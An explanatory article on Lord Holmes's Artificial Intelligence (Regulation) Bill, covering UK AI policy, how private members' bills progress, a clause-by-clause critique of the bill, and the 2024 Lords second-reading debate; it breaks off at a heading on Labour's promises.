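# Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill and its fate in Parliament

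## UK policy on AI in 2023 and how a private member's bill becomes law

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill was a proposal for a general UK law on artificial intelligence. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced it in November 2023 and again in March 2025. It would have required ministers to create an AI Authority, a public body to coordinate the regulators that already oversee AI in their sectors. It would also have made principles for AI part of the law, and not only government policy. The Lords passed the first version in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament closed for that year's general election. The second version got no further than its formal introduction.

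When Lord Holmes introduced his bill, the government had already decided against such a law for the time being. Because he was not a minister, it was a private member's bill, which is a bill introduced by an MP or peer outside the government, usually with no guarantee of parliamentary time. The government's policy and the rules for private members' bills explain much of what happened to the bill.

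### The White Paper of March 2023

A white paper is a document in which a UK government states what it means to do about a subject, often ahead of a bill. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which the Science Secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023, ministers announced that there would be no bill, at least at first. They set out five principles instead, for every sector of the economy:

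- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely, and the people responsible should keep managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how it reaches its results.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights or discriminate unfairly.
- Accountability and governance: someone identifiable should answer for the system.
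- Contestability and redress: people whom an AI decision harms should have a way to dispute it.

The job of applying these principles fell to existing UK regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data and the Financial Conduct Authority for banks and insurers. They got no new duty to apply the principles and no new powers to enforce them, so they could act against a harmful use of AI only where existing law allowed it.

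Donelan's case for this was that risk depends on how AI is used. She gave the example that using a chatbot to summarise a long article is very different from using the same technology to get medical advice. If so, it makes sense to regulate AI at the point of use, and the people who know the sector are best placed to do it. Ministers also wrote that "rigid and onerous" requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond quickly as the technology changed. The European Union was then negotiating a single AI law, and the UK, as a non-member, could offer companies lighter regulation. The industry was already sizeable. The House of Lords Library (2023), briefing peers for a debate that July, cited a government study that counted 3,170 AI companies in the UK, with £10.6 billion in AI revenue and about 50,000 people in AI jobs.

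The White Paper accepted a surprising amount of the opposing case. It described the existing law on AI as a "complex patchwork" and expressed concern at reports from businesses that the lack of cross-cutting rules created uncertainty and could itself stifle innovation. Many respondents to an earlier policy paper had argued strongly for more central coordination. The UK government ruled out a new AI regulator but answered these concerns with support functions inside its own departments. Officials would monitor how the framework was working, assess risks across the economy, look for gaps and support regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products on real customers under a regulator's supervision.

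Ministers expected to place regulators under a legal duty to have due regard to the five principles after an initial period, "when parliamentary time allows". The duty would oblige regulators to weigh the principles when making decisions but leave them free to judge how the principles applied in a given case. Ministers would not introduce it if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it. Their dispute with Lord Holmes was therefore narrower than whether to legislate at all. JD Supra's *UK AI Regulation Bill* describes his bill as largely reflecting the government's own approach. He wanted to legislate at once for coordination and principles and give the coordinating role to a new body, while ministers wanted to keep that role within government and see how the framework worked first.

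### The autumn of 2023

Events in November showed that ministers were in no hurry to legislate. On 1 and 2 November the government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments signed a declaration and leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their most advanced models, but these commitments were all voluntary. The government also announced an AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), which tests advanced models but is not a regulator.

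The King's Speech followed on 7 November. The government writes this speech, and the monarch reads it at the State Opening of Parliament to announce the laws that ministers plan for the coming session. It proposed no AI legislation, which the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pointed out, according to *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill* (2023) on the legal blog Data Protection Report. The due regard duty would have needed an Act, so it was also missing from the government's timetable.

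Lord Holmes had been working on the subject for some years by then. Christopher Holmes was a Paralympic swimmer, then a solicitor, then a director at the organising committee for the London 2012 Games, and entered the Lords in September 2013. UK Parliament's *Lord Holmes of Richmond* lists him as a member of the Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee in 2017 and 2018 and of the Science and Technology Committee from 2021 to January 2024. The OECD's *Christopher Holmes* credits him as a co-author of the AI committee's 2018 report.

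In *UK Leadership on AI Regulation*, written in early 2024, Holmes explained his bill by citing a July 2023 report on UK regulation by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, which had called for urgency. He complained that eight months had passed since then. In Computer Weekly's interview *Lord Holmes*, he described the government's policy as "wait and see" and argued that this was not good enough while AI was already harming people.

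### Getting a bill through the Lords

Any peer may introduce a bill, but finding time to debate it is harder, and an early place in the queue helps. UK Parliament's *Public bills*, a chapter of the Lords' procedural handbook, sets out how that order is decided. A parliamentary session usually lasts about a year, and the Lords hold a ballot two working days after each State Opening. Each peer may enter one bill and needs only a title at that point. Officials draw up to 25 entries, and the winners introduce their bills in the order drawn, two each sitting day. UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills ballot 2023* (2023) shows that Lord Holmes came sixth in the ballot of 9 November 2023, which gave him a slot on 22 November.

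A bill then goes through five stages in the Lords:

1. At introduction and first reading the peer reads out the bill's long title and the House agrees without debate. It can hardly do otherwise, as members have not yet seen the text.
2. At second reading peers debate the general principles and a minister gives the government's view.
3. In committee they can amend the text line by line.
4. At report stage they can amend it again.
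5. Third reading allows some last tidying, after which the House passes the bill.

If nobody proposes an amendment in committee, the bill can skip the report stage. The handbook recommends gaps between stages, including two weekends before second reading and 14 days between second reading and committee, so even an unopposed bill takes several weeks.

The Lords' formal procedure for a private member's bill is almost identical to that for a government bill. In practice, though, government bills usually come first, and the peer in charge has to negotiate dates with the Government Whips Office, the ministers who manage business in the House. According to the Lords section of *Private Members' Bills* (2019), a guide by the Hansard Society, a research charity that studies Parliament, peers do not generally talk these bills out and seldom force a vote on one at second reading. A minister who dislikes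 a bill can therefore state the objections, let it go through and rely on the Commons to stop it, so passing the Lords is weaker evidence of support than it sounds.

### Why Lords bills stop in the Commons

A private member's bill that arrives from the Lords cannot progress in the Commons until an MP takes charge of it. Under Commons Standing Order 57A, it has its first reading on the day the MP notifies the clerks. The MP then has to find a Friday for its debate, because private members' bills have priority over government business on only thirteen Fridays in a session.

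MPs hold their own ballot, and its 20 winners can claim the top places on the first seven Fridays. From the eighth Friday, the bills that have got furthest take priority, and those still waiting for a second reading come last. A bill that has just passed the Lords still needs its second reading in the Commons. It has usually arrived late in the session too, so it ranks behind the MPs' bills in both parts of the timetable.

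The Commons part of the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) explains that only the first bill listed for a Friday is certain of a debate. Debate stops at 2.30pm and by custom the Speaker sets no time limits on speeches, so one or two MPs can talk until time runs out. Supporters can force a decision with a closure motion, but at least 100 MPs have to vote for it, on a day when most are in their constituencies.

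After 2.30pm a clerk reads out the titles of the bills that MPs have not reached. A bill can still get its second reading at this point without debate, on the reasoning that a measure nobody opposes does not need one, so a single MP can stop it by calling out "object". The sponsor then names another Friday, when the same thing can happen again. The objection often comes from the government. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* reports that government whips have become less inclined to object to every undebated bill, and that more bills now get through this way, though it is still rare.

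Ministers also have control over bills that involve public spending. A Lords bill whose main object is to spend public funds can proceed in the Commons only as a government bill. Where spending is a side effect, the Commons committee cannot consider the clauses until the House has passed a money resolution, which only the government can propose. A bill to set up a new public authority is likely to face this difficulty because the authority's staff must be paid.

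In February 2019 a single Conservative MP, Christopher Chope, used these rules to block a Lords bill to strengthen the courts' powers to protect girls at risk of female genital mutilation. The bill was popular, and it became law after ministers took it up themselves. It was the only private member's bill from the Lords to become law in the 2017 to 2019 session.

### The end of the session, and the odds

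All this has to happen before the session ends. Prorogation closes a session, and dissolution ends the Parliament before a general election. A bill falls if it has not received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, by prorogation. Ministers can ask to carry some government bills over into the next session, but UK Parliament's *Carrying bills over to another session* confirms that other bills cannot be carried over and that no bill survives an election. A peer who wants to revive a fallen bill has to introduce it again and repeat every stage, including any already completed in the Lords.

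Few private members' bills that start in the Lords become law before the session ends. The table uses official answers to peers' questions, as reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills*. Later figures for 2022–23 come from the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* and Parallel Parliament's *Lords PMBs of the 2022-23 Session*. The two organisations' counts of bills introduced differ slightly in some years.

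| Session | Private members' bills introduced in the Lords | Reached the Commons | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 51 | 5 | 0 |
| 2017–19 | 74 | 11 | 1 |
| 2019 (under a month) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019–21 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021–22 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| 2022–23 | 43 | 12 | 1 |

Of these 339 bills, 38 got as far as the Commons and two became law. In 2023–24, the session of Lord Holmes's first bill, peers introduced 28 and none became law. According to the Hansard Society, five of more than 500 Lords bills, or about 1%, became law from 2010 to 2024. MPs who won a place in the Commons ballot did far better, with 83 Acts from 220 places.

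Given these odds, a peer may reasonably introduce a bill for some purpose other than passing it. The Institute for Government notes that members often use such bills to argue for a change in the law, hoping ministers will adopt it. Holmes similarly wrote that he had drafted his bill to engage other parliamentarians and the government with the ideas and with "the concrete steps" he thought the country needed to take.

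## What the bill would have required, clause by clause

Lord Holmes's bill had nine clauses on five pages when he introduced it on 22 November 2023 as HL Bill 11 (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*). Most of its duties would have fallen on the Secretary of State (the responsible cabinet minister) or the new AI Authority. The rules for businesses were mostly to come later in regulations (secondary legislation), which are detailed laws that ministers make under powers in an Act.

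Clause 9 would have brought the Act into force on the day it passed, but few of its duties could have started then, because the Authority would not yet have existed and ministers would not yet have written the regulations. Some regulations would have needed the approval of both Houses (the affirmative procedure), while others would have stood unless one House rejected them (the negative procedure).

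| Clause | Who must do what | What has to happen first | Procedure for regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The minister creates the AI Authority | Nothing, but there is no deadline | Affirmative |
| 2 | The Authority has regard to 14 principles | The Authority has to exist | Affirmative, to change the principles |
| 3 | The Authority works with regulators on sandboxes | The Authority has to exist | Negative, to change the definition |
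| 4(1) | Businesses appoint an AI officer | The minister consults the Authority and makes regulations | Negative |
| 4(2) | Some companies report on their use of AI | Nothing | Negative, to change the wording |
| 5 | Developers keep records, suppliers label products, businesses allow audits | The minister consults the Authority and makes regulations | Negative |
| 6 | The Authority engages the public | The Authority has to exist | None |

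Regulations that create an offence, or that charge fees, penalties or fines, need the affirmative procedure whichever clause they come under.

### The AI Authority

Clause 1 would give the Authority 11 functions. Four concern existing regulation. The Authority would have to ensure that "relevant regulators" take account of AI and align their approaches to it. It would also have to look for gaps in their responsibilities and coordinate a review of laws such as those on product safety, privacy and consumer protection. Three more functions are to monitor how well the regulatory framework works, assess risks from AI across the economy and look ahead to new technology. The remaining four are closer to services: supporting test beds and sandboxes, accrediting independent AI auditors, educating businesses and the public, and promoting compatibility with other countries' rules.

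Much of this resembles the support functions that the White Paper had already given to government departments. In his March 2024 speech explaining the clauses, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*, Lord Holmes told peers that the Authority would not be much bigger in scope than the unit the science department was planning, and that he did not want a "do-it-all" regulator. The main difference is that an Act would set out the functions and give them to a separate body.

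Clause 1 is less clear about how the Authority would have done its job. The Authority would have had to "ensure" that regulators take account of AI, but the clause gives it no power to direct a regulator, demand information from a company or investigate a complaint. The clause also doesn't cover the Authority's budget or who would appoint its members. Ministers might have dealt with some of this in the regulations creating the Authority, but the clause doesn't require them to.

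The bill also never defines "relevant regulators", although clauses 1 and 3 both depend on the term. When Lord Davies of Brixton asked about this, Lord Holmes conceded that he was probably making the word "relevant" do "some quite heavy lifting". He meant all the economic regulators and every other regulator in a sector where people develop, deploy or use AI, which would be almost all of them. That definition is workable, but he gave it only in debate, so a regulator that did not want the Authority's attention could have disputed whether it was relevant. Listing the regulators in the bill would have settled the matter.

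### The 14 principles and whom they bind

The first five principles in clause 2 are those of the White Paper, from safety to contestability and redress. Lord Holmes added nine more:

- Businesses that build or use AI should be open about doing so, test their systems thoroughly and openly, and obey existing law, for example on data protection and intellectual property. (These count as three principles.)
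- AI should comply with equality law, be inclusive by design, avoid unlawful discrimination, meet the needs of poorer, older and disabled people, and generate data that others can find and reuse. (These count as five.)
- Any burden on a person or activity should be proportionate to its benefits, taking into account the risk, the cost and the UK's international competitiveness.

Clause 2 opens with the words "The AI Authority must have regard to the principles", and it places no duty on anyone else. Even the Authority's duty is fairly weak, as it only has to weigh the principles. The clause is easy to misread because some of the principles describe what businesses should do. *The relaunched UK AI Regulation Bill* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, wrongly says that businesses "are to adhere to" the five White Paper principles.

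The bill would have put the White Paper's principles on a statutory footing, but its duty to consider them would have applied to fewer bodies than the duty ministers had said they might introduce, which would have covered the regulators themselves. Under Lord Holmes's text, the Financial Conduct Authority, for example, would have had no duty to consider fairness in AI, though it would have dealt with an AI Authority that had one. Whittaker, in *AI Regulations for the UK?*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, treated the two proposals as complementary, with the Authority making sure that regulators met the government's duty if Parliament enacted it. On that reading, the principles would have needed a second piece of legislation to have much force.

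### Sandboxes

Clause 3 requires the Authority to work with regulators to build regulatory sandboxes for AI. Firms would use them to run small tests with clear objectives, and regulators would help the firms choose safeguards for consumers. Lord Holmes took the idea from the UK's sandbox for financial technology, which dates from 2016. He told peers that more than 50 jurisdictions had copied it.

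The bill's definition of a sandbox reads like one for financial services. It refers to "authorised firms" and "regulated activities", which make sense for a bank but not for a company selling AI tools to schools, where no regulator authorises firms in this way. The sandbox would have offered advice and supervision, but the clause contains no power to relax any legal requirement during a test. A firm that needed authorisation would have had to get it, or register, before starting.

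### AI officers and company reports

Under clause 4, the minister must make regulations requiring any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have a designated AI officer. The officer must ensure that the business uses AI in a safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory way. The officer must also ensure that the data it uses is unbiased, but only "so far as reasonably practicable". The first duty has no such limit, so an officer could take every sensible precaution and still be in breach after one biased result.

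Clause 4 has no exemption for small firms, so a two-person shop that answers customers with a chatbot would have needed an AI officer. Lord Holmes replied that he meant a role, not a whole person, and that the proportionality principle would keep it from being a burden. But that principle applied to the Authority, while the minister would have written the rules on officers. The Authority could have raised proportionality only when consulted. Clause 4 also lacks clause 5's express provision for regulations to treat different cases differently.

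The other half of clause 4 would have changed the law at once. It would have added AI to what a company must cover in its strategic report, the part of the annual report that helps shareholders judge how the directors have performed. A company would have had to describe its development, deployment or use of AI and give the name and activities of its AI officer. Very few businesses would have had to meet these reporting requirements, which Lord Holmes described as "well understood by any business". The bill inserts the new words into section 414C(7) of the *Companies Act 2006*, which begins "In the case of a quoted company". *Guidance on the Strategic Report Appendix II and Appendix III*, from the UK's accounting regulator, the FRC, defines a quoted company as one whose shares are on the UK's official list, officially listed in a European Economic Area state, or traded on the New York Stock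 Exchange or NASDAQ. That excludes private companies, including any start-up that has not yet sold shares to the public.

Even quoted companies need to include this information only as far as it is necessary for understanding the business. The Act also requires a company to say so if it leaves out any of the three existing topics (the environment, employees and social issues). Lord Holmes's bill did not extend that requirement to AI, the new fourth topic, so a company could have left AI out without saying so.

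### Training data, labelling and audit

Clause 5 contains the heaviest obligations on industry, all of which would take effect only through regulations. Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent to use that material and had met their copyright obligations. Suppliers of products or services involving AI would have to give customers health warnings, labels and a chance to give or refuse consent in advance. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have to let auditors accredited by the Authority examine their processes and systems.

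The clause is badly laid out. It begins a list with the words "any person involved in training AI must", and the first two items, on records and assurances, follow on correctly. The next two have their own subjects, "any person supplying a product or service" and "any business", but are in the same list. Lord Holmes told peers that the labelling would apply wherever AI was part of a product or service, so his intention is clear. But a shop selling software that another company had trained could have argued that the clause gave ministers no power over the shop. A short amendment making the last two items separate paragraphs would have removed the doubt.

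The more serious problem for writers, musicians and photographers is what counts as consent. Lord Holmes told the Lords that creative workers wanted to take part in AI in a "consented, negotiated, paid-for manner" and that his bill would change the way companies took their work. But the bill does not require companies to pay, and it allows regulations to treat consent as either express (opt-in) or implied (opt-out), so ministers could have decided that anyone who had not objected had agreed. When the government later proposed an opt-out for AI training, *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (Holmes, 2025) reported creators' objections that opting out would be very time-consuming and perhaps technically impossible, although Holmes's own bill would have let ministers choose the same approach. Developers would also have sent their records to the Authority, which had no duty to publish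 them, so a photographer might never have learned that a developer's records included her pictures.

### Public engagement and the definition of AI

Clause 6, which Lord Holmes called "probably the most important clause in the Bill", would have required the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement on the opportunities and risks of AI, and to consult people on how best to do it. He cited Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies, a form of public consultation on AI, as a model. Once the Authority existed, the duty would have applied without further regulations, but the Authority would not have had to act on what people told it.

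Clause 7 defines AI as technology that enables the programming or training of a device or software to achieve a specific objective by perceiving environments through data, interpreting data with automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and making recommendations, predictions or decisions. The definition expressly includes generative AI, such as large language models. The White Paper had deliberately avoided a definition, as Whittaker pointed out, because the government wanted to regulate uses and not the technology. It instead identified autonomy and adaptability as the features that might call for special treatment, and neither appears in clause 7.

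The main wording of the bill's definition of AI was already in UK law, in *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021) regulations, which help determine which company takeovers buyers must report to the government. In *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence*, those regulations explain that "cognitive abilities" means abilities such as reasoning, perception, planning and problem solving, then list the specific activities that bring a company within the rules. Lord Holmes's bill omits both the explanation and the list, so its definition could plausibly cover a spelling checker or a spam filter, and any business using one would need an AI officer. He told peers that he had drawn the definition broadly on purpose and that they should debate it.

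The bill does not treat the most powerful AI models differently from others. It has no threshold for identifying them, no requirement to test them before release or report serious incidents, and no power to stop a release. It does not mention the AI Safety Institute, so companies' agreements to let governments test their models would have remained voluntary. The duties to supply training-data records and accept audits would have applied both to developers of such models and to a student training a small model for coursework. By contrast, Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a law firm's monthly review, describes a draft EU code with 16 safety and security commitments only for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Lord Holmes's Authority would have monitored risks across the economy, which could include those from advanced models, but it could not have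 imposed similar commitments.

### Fines, and ministers' power to rewrite the Act

Clause 8 would have allowed regulations to create offences and impose fees, penalties and fines. The text names no offence and sets no maximum fine, though Lord Holmes said the clause gave the bill "teeth". A business could not have told from it whether failing to appoint an AI officer would be a crime or cost it money. The clause would also have required ministers to lay regulations before the Scottish Parliament, the Senedd in Wales or the Northern Ireland Assembly if the regulations applied there. Laying a document only means formally presenting it, and none of these bodies would have had a vote, although Lord Holmes told peers that regulations would have to "go through" them.

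Ministers could also have changed the Act itself by regulations, under what lawyers call a Henry VIII power. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks whether bills give ministers too much power, drew peers' attention to this in its *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (14 December 2023). It pointed out that ministers could rewrite the Authority's 11 functions in clause 1, the 14 principles in clause 2 and the elaborate definition of "regulatory sandbox" in clause 3, and that they could dissolve the Authority. The committee concluded that ministers would have "wide powers to rewrite significant parts of the Bill". It did not recommend an amendment, and it acknowledged that peers who bring private members' bills lack the officials and professional drafters who help ministers.

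A minister who disliked the Authority could have consulted "such persons as he or she considers appropriate" and then asked both Houses to approve its abolition, which is easier than passing a new Act. This power was awkward for a bill meant to make AI policy depend less on the government of the day. Still, the required vote in each House would have given the Authority some protection, which the government's own support functions lacked because ministers could close them whenever they liked.

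Under the negative procedure, a minister could have made other changes without a vote, such as rewriting the definition of a sandbox or cutting back the duties of AI officers. The power in clause 4, which the committee did not discuss, also covered the wording that the bill would have added to the Companies Act, so a minister could have removed the AI reporting requirement unless either House objected.

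### The text of 2025

The Lords made one change to the first bill before passing it, adding a privilege amendment at third reading on 10 May 2024. This is a standard sentence stating that a bill places no charge on public funds. The Lords add it in deference to the Commons' control over public money, and the Commons normally remove it.

Lord Holmes introduced his second bill, HL Bill 76, on 4 March 2025, 15 months after the first, with almost no changes and without revising it to answer the committee's criticism. Whittaker reported in a follow-up article that the bill "remains the same" as in November 2023, and Osborne Clarke's summary matches the earlier provisions on the Authority, sandboxes, officers, training data, labelling and audits. One visible difference is the year in the short title, which is 2025 instead of 2024 in Digital Policy Alert's technology law tracker entry, *Artificial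 Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority was introduced* (2025).

### A job applicant whom AI screening rejects

In the second reading debate, Lord Holmes asked where people could go if an AI system wrongly kept them off a job shortlist. In *8 Realities* he gave the example of a recent graduate who keeps applying for jobs she is qualified for, never gets an interview and suspects that the screening software discriminates against her. He wrote that clauses 1, 2 and 4 could help. Suppose a private company's software rejects her application before anyone reads it.

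She can already bring a claim under the Equality Act 2010 if she can show unlawful discrimination, for example because of her sex, race or disability. Data protection law also gives her safeguards when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects her, including ways to contest the decision and have a person review it. But *Recruitment rewired*, which the Information Commissioner's Office based on evidence gathered from more than 30 employers up to January 2026, found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without all the safeguards the law requires. It also found that employers needed to tell candidates more about automation, so her first difficulty is finding out how the decision was made.

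Lord Holmes's bill would change nothing for her on the day it became law. There would be no Authority, so nobody would have a duty to consider the principles of fairness and redress. The new reporting rule would not apply to her employer, which is not a quoted company. Even if it did, she would at best find a general statement about AI in a shareholder report months later.

Once ministers had created the Authority, it could study recruitment in its search for gaps. It might find that the Information Commissioner and the equality regulator each covered part of the problem, and press them to agree on a common approach. That could help later applicants, but the Authority could not order the company to reconsider her application, and handling complaints is not among its 11 functions.

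Regulations under clause 4 would then require the company to appoint an AI officer with a duty to prevent biased and discriminatory use. This is probably the most useful change for her, because someone inside the company would be responsible for checking the software. But the officer would not have to explain the decision to her or reply to her letter, and the company would not have to publish the officer's name. If ministers had made breaking the rules an offence, any fine would go to the state, not to her.

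The labelling rules in clause 5 would probably not protect her either, because they cover "customers", and the customer for screening software is the employer that buys it. An accredited auditor might discover that the software marked down people like her, which would be valuable evidence for an Equality Act claim, but the bill gives her no right to see the audit.

The bill would therefore not have given her a right of redress at any stage. Under clause 2, regulation should deliver "contestability and redress", but the clause leaves that to others. To give her a remedy, the bill would have needed a right to an explanation and a named body that could hear her complaint and overturn the decision or award compensation. In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, Holmes (2026) still cited limited or non-existent routes to explanation, challenge and redress as a reason to pass the bill. The Authority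 would have had a duty to look for such gaps, but closing this one would have required another law.

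## The Lords debates of 2024 and the end of the first bill

The Lords held the second reading of Lord Holmes's first bill on Friday 22 March 2024, four months after he introduced it. Hansard's *Second Reading*, the official record, contains speeches by 20 peers. Most welcomed the bill, and only one backbencher, the Conservative Baroness Stowell of Beeston, said outright that she could not support it. Viscount Camrose, the junior science minister who replied for the government, expressed "reservations".

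Camrose and Lord Holmes both wanted regulation to rest on principles, and Lord Holmes had taken the first five in his bill from Camrose's government. Camrose also accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once governments better understood the risks of the most capable AI systems. They disagreed about whether the principles needed legal force now, whether a separate body should coordinate the regulators, and how long to wait before legislating.

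### Whether the principles needed legal force

Lord Holmes argued that if the principles were "good enough to be in the White Paper", Parliament should commit to them in law. The Bishop of Worcester agreed. He thought large technology companies had repeatedly put profit ahead of users' safety, and he wanted financial penalties for those that deliberately ignored the principles.

Camrose answered that regulators could already act on AI within their remits, and that a trial period without a legal duty would leave the government free to adjust its approach. He still expected the government to need the due regard duty later. He had asked the main regulators to publish their AI plans by 30 April, and the government was spending £10 million to improve their AI skills.

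This is a reasonable way to test principles where a regulator has suitable powers, but it works less well where none does. Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, pointed out that private workplaces had no effective regulator, so a trial would reveal little about practices such as employers using AI to reject job applicants. The bill would not have satisfied the Bishop either, since its principles did not bind companies.

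### A central authority or the existing regulators

Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, made the main case for cross-sector regulation. He said the courts had sometimes made the mistake of creating separate rules for separate markets during the industrial revolution, and that AI needed consistent standards. He wanted an independent regulator that worked in the open, so he objected to leaving the work to "a small body within a ministry". Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, argued on more practical grounds that AI experts are scarce and that adding AI to the duties of already busy regulators would produce "fairly dilute and feeble" results.

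Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, cited a statement issued the week before by leading Western and Chinese AI scientists, which urged governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. He argued that the UK needed a "dedicated, unitary, high-expertise and very well-funded" AI regulator. The bill would not have created one, since its Authority could not have given orders to anyone. Lord Thomas thought that another large statutory regulator would drive businesses away, and he suggested a return to self-regulation with independent oversight. Both peers could back the bill, despite wanting nearly opposite things from it, because it left so much about the Authority open.

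The main critics of a central body were all Conservatives (Parallel Parliament, *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024*, 2024). Baroness Stowell chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had published a report on large language models the month before. She wanted existing regulators to have the means to hold technology companies to account in their own sectors, and she feared that extensive rules would protect the biggest companies from competition. Lord Vaizey of Didcot, a former minister for the digital economy, thought it was the wrong time to create an AI safety regulator. Regulators already worked together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and he complained that there were now so many other bodies that their responsibilities were confusing. Lord Ranger of Northwood doubted that a single authority could regulate AI. He argued that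 it would need "vast cross-cutting capability and resources" to carry out everything in the bill.

Lord Holmes never really answered Lord Ranger. The small body he had described to the House would have struggled to accredit auditors, monitor risks across the economy, support sandboxes and run a long-term programme of public engagement. Lord Vaizey's complaint does not clearly support either side, because a new authority might have added to the confusion or resolved it.

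Lord Young of Cookham, another Conservative, called the bill a "heroic first shot" at AI legislation. If the rest of it did not survive, he wanted to keep the Authority's duty to look for gaps between regulators. He had searched the government's papers for a list of the UK's regulators and what each covers, but had not found one. For example, the Department for Education is responsible for schools, Ofsted inspects them, Ofqual deals with exams and the Office for Students covers universities, but he could not tell which of them was looking at AI that marks homework or tutors children at home.

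This was probably the best argument for coordination made that day, but it does not depend on a new authority. Camrose replied that the government would review gaps in regulators' powers itself, through what he called a central function in the science department. He allowed that this function might one day move out of central government. On this point the two sides differed mainly over whether the review should be a legal duty or something ministers could drop.

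### Whether to legislate yet

Camrose objected mainly to the bill's timing. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) reproduces his speech, in which he warned that legislating too soon could produce ineffective or disproportionate measures, or ones that would "quickly become out of date". The government was still consulting experts about possible binding rules for highly capable general-purpose models and planned to publish the findings later that year.

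Lord Holmes had asked what ministers would know "in, say, 12 months' time that we do not know now" about subjects such as consumer protection, intellectual property and labelling. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party group), quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the government's approach as "all eyes, no hands". The institute meant that the government had become good at watching for AI risks but had not given itself the powers or resources to prevent them. Lord Holmes repeated the phrase in his closing speech and added a Yorkshire saying, "see all, hear all, do nowt".

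Camrose did not answer the question about 12 months. His argument for waiting was strongest for the most capable models, which were changing quickly and which the AI Safety Institute had only recently begun to test. But Lord Holmes was mostly asking about matters that ministers could decide without knowing what next year's models could do, such as whether someone refused a loan by an AI system should have somewhere to complain. Camrose also gave no date or test for when the government would understand enough. Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, cited the discouraging precedent of property agents, a much simpler industry. A working group had recommended regulating them five years earlier and ministers had sounded positive, but nothing had happened.

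The bill was also less likely than most to become outdated, because the government could have rewritten much of it by regulations. Camrose did not mention this power, which the Delegated Powers Committee had criticised, but it would have been useful to a government worried about keeping up with the technology.

Lord Fairfax suspected other reasons for the delay. He reported suspicions that the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had come under the influence of the companies he should be regulating, and that ministers did not want to upset those companies while the AI Safety Institute was negotiating access to their models. He gave no evidence for the first suspicion, but the second is plausible because the companies were giving access voluntarily.

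### AI officers, labels and innovation

Camrose thought it was too soon to require AI officers, even for the most capable systems, and that for most uses of AI the burden could be out of proportion to the risk. His concern about the burden was reasonable, because the bill had no exemption for small firms. Baroness Kidron was the officers' main defender. The head of the International Association of Privacy Professionals had told her that the world would need hundreds of thousands of AI professionals and that the UK was well placed to train them. His association sells professional training and certificates, so he had an interest in making that case. If trained people were that scarce, businesses would also have struggled to find an officer each.

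Camrose told peers that no technology for labelling and identifying AI had yet been proved to work at scale. That is a fair objection to a law requiring a hidden mark in every AI-generated image, but Lord Holmes's clause was about telling customers that a product or service involved AI, which a company can do with a printed notice. Lord Ranger's criticism was closer to the text. He thought that starting with "unambiguous health warnings" would make it harder to build public confidence in AI. The bill's definition of AI was so broad that the warnings might have appeared on many harmless products, and customers would soon have stopped reading them.

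Baroness Moyo supported the bill but thought it put too much weight on reducing risk. Supporting innovation was only one of the Authority's functions, and she feared that its staff would treat innovation as secondary and become risk-averse. This criticism was a little unfair to Lord Holmes, who had included a clause on sandboxes and a principle about the UK's competitiveness, but she was right that the Authority would have been free to choose its own priorities.

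She and Lord Holmes both quoted an estimate by the accountancy firm PwC that AI could add more than $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. She used it to show how much heavy regulation might cost, and he used it to argue for "right-sized regulation" that would attract investment. The figure supports neither argument, because PwC was estimating what AI might contribute, not how regulation would affect that. Viscount Chandos came nearest to offering evidence on regulation itself. He reported that a representative of the drug company Merck had told a Lords committee that life sciences thrive in countries with strong regulation. That is a weak guide to AI, because it is one company's opinion about an industry with long-established approval rules.

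### Payment for artists

Lord Freyberg, a crossbencher with a background in the visual arts, spoke about artists whose work companies use to train image generators. Lists leaked in January 2024 named more than 16,000 artists whose work the company Midjourney had allegedly used without their consent. DACS, an artists' copyright society to which he belongs, had surveyed artists and their representatives. Of the 1,000 who responded, 74% were concerned about companies training AI on their work and 89% wanted more regulation of AI. Worried artists may have been more likely to reply, so the true figures could be lower.

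Lord Freyberg welcomed the bill's rule on informed consent but told the House that artists would have liked a specific clause on payment, which the bill lacked. Baroness Stowell opposed the bill but thought there was a clear case for the government to act on copyright now and update the law. Ministers could therefore have legislated on copyright with support from both sides of the debate. Camrose offered only an update on the government's approach "soon".

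### What Labour promised

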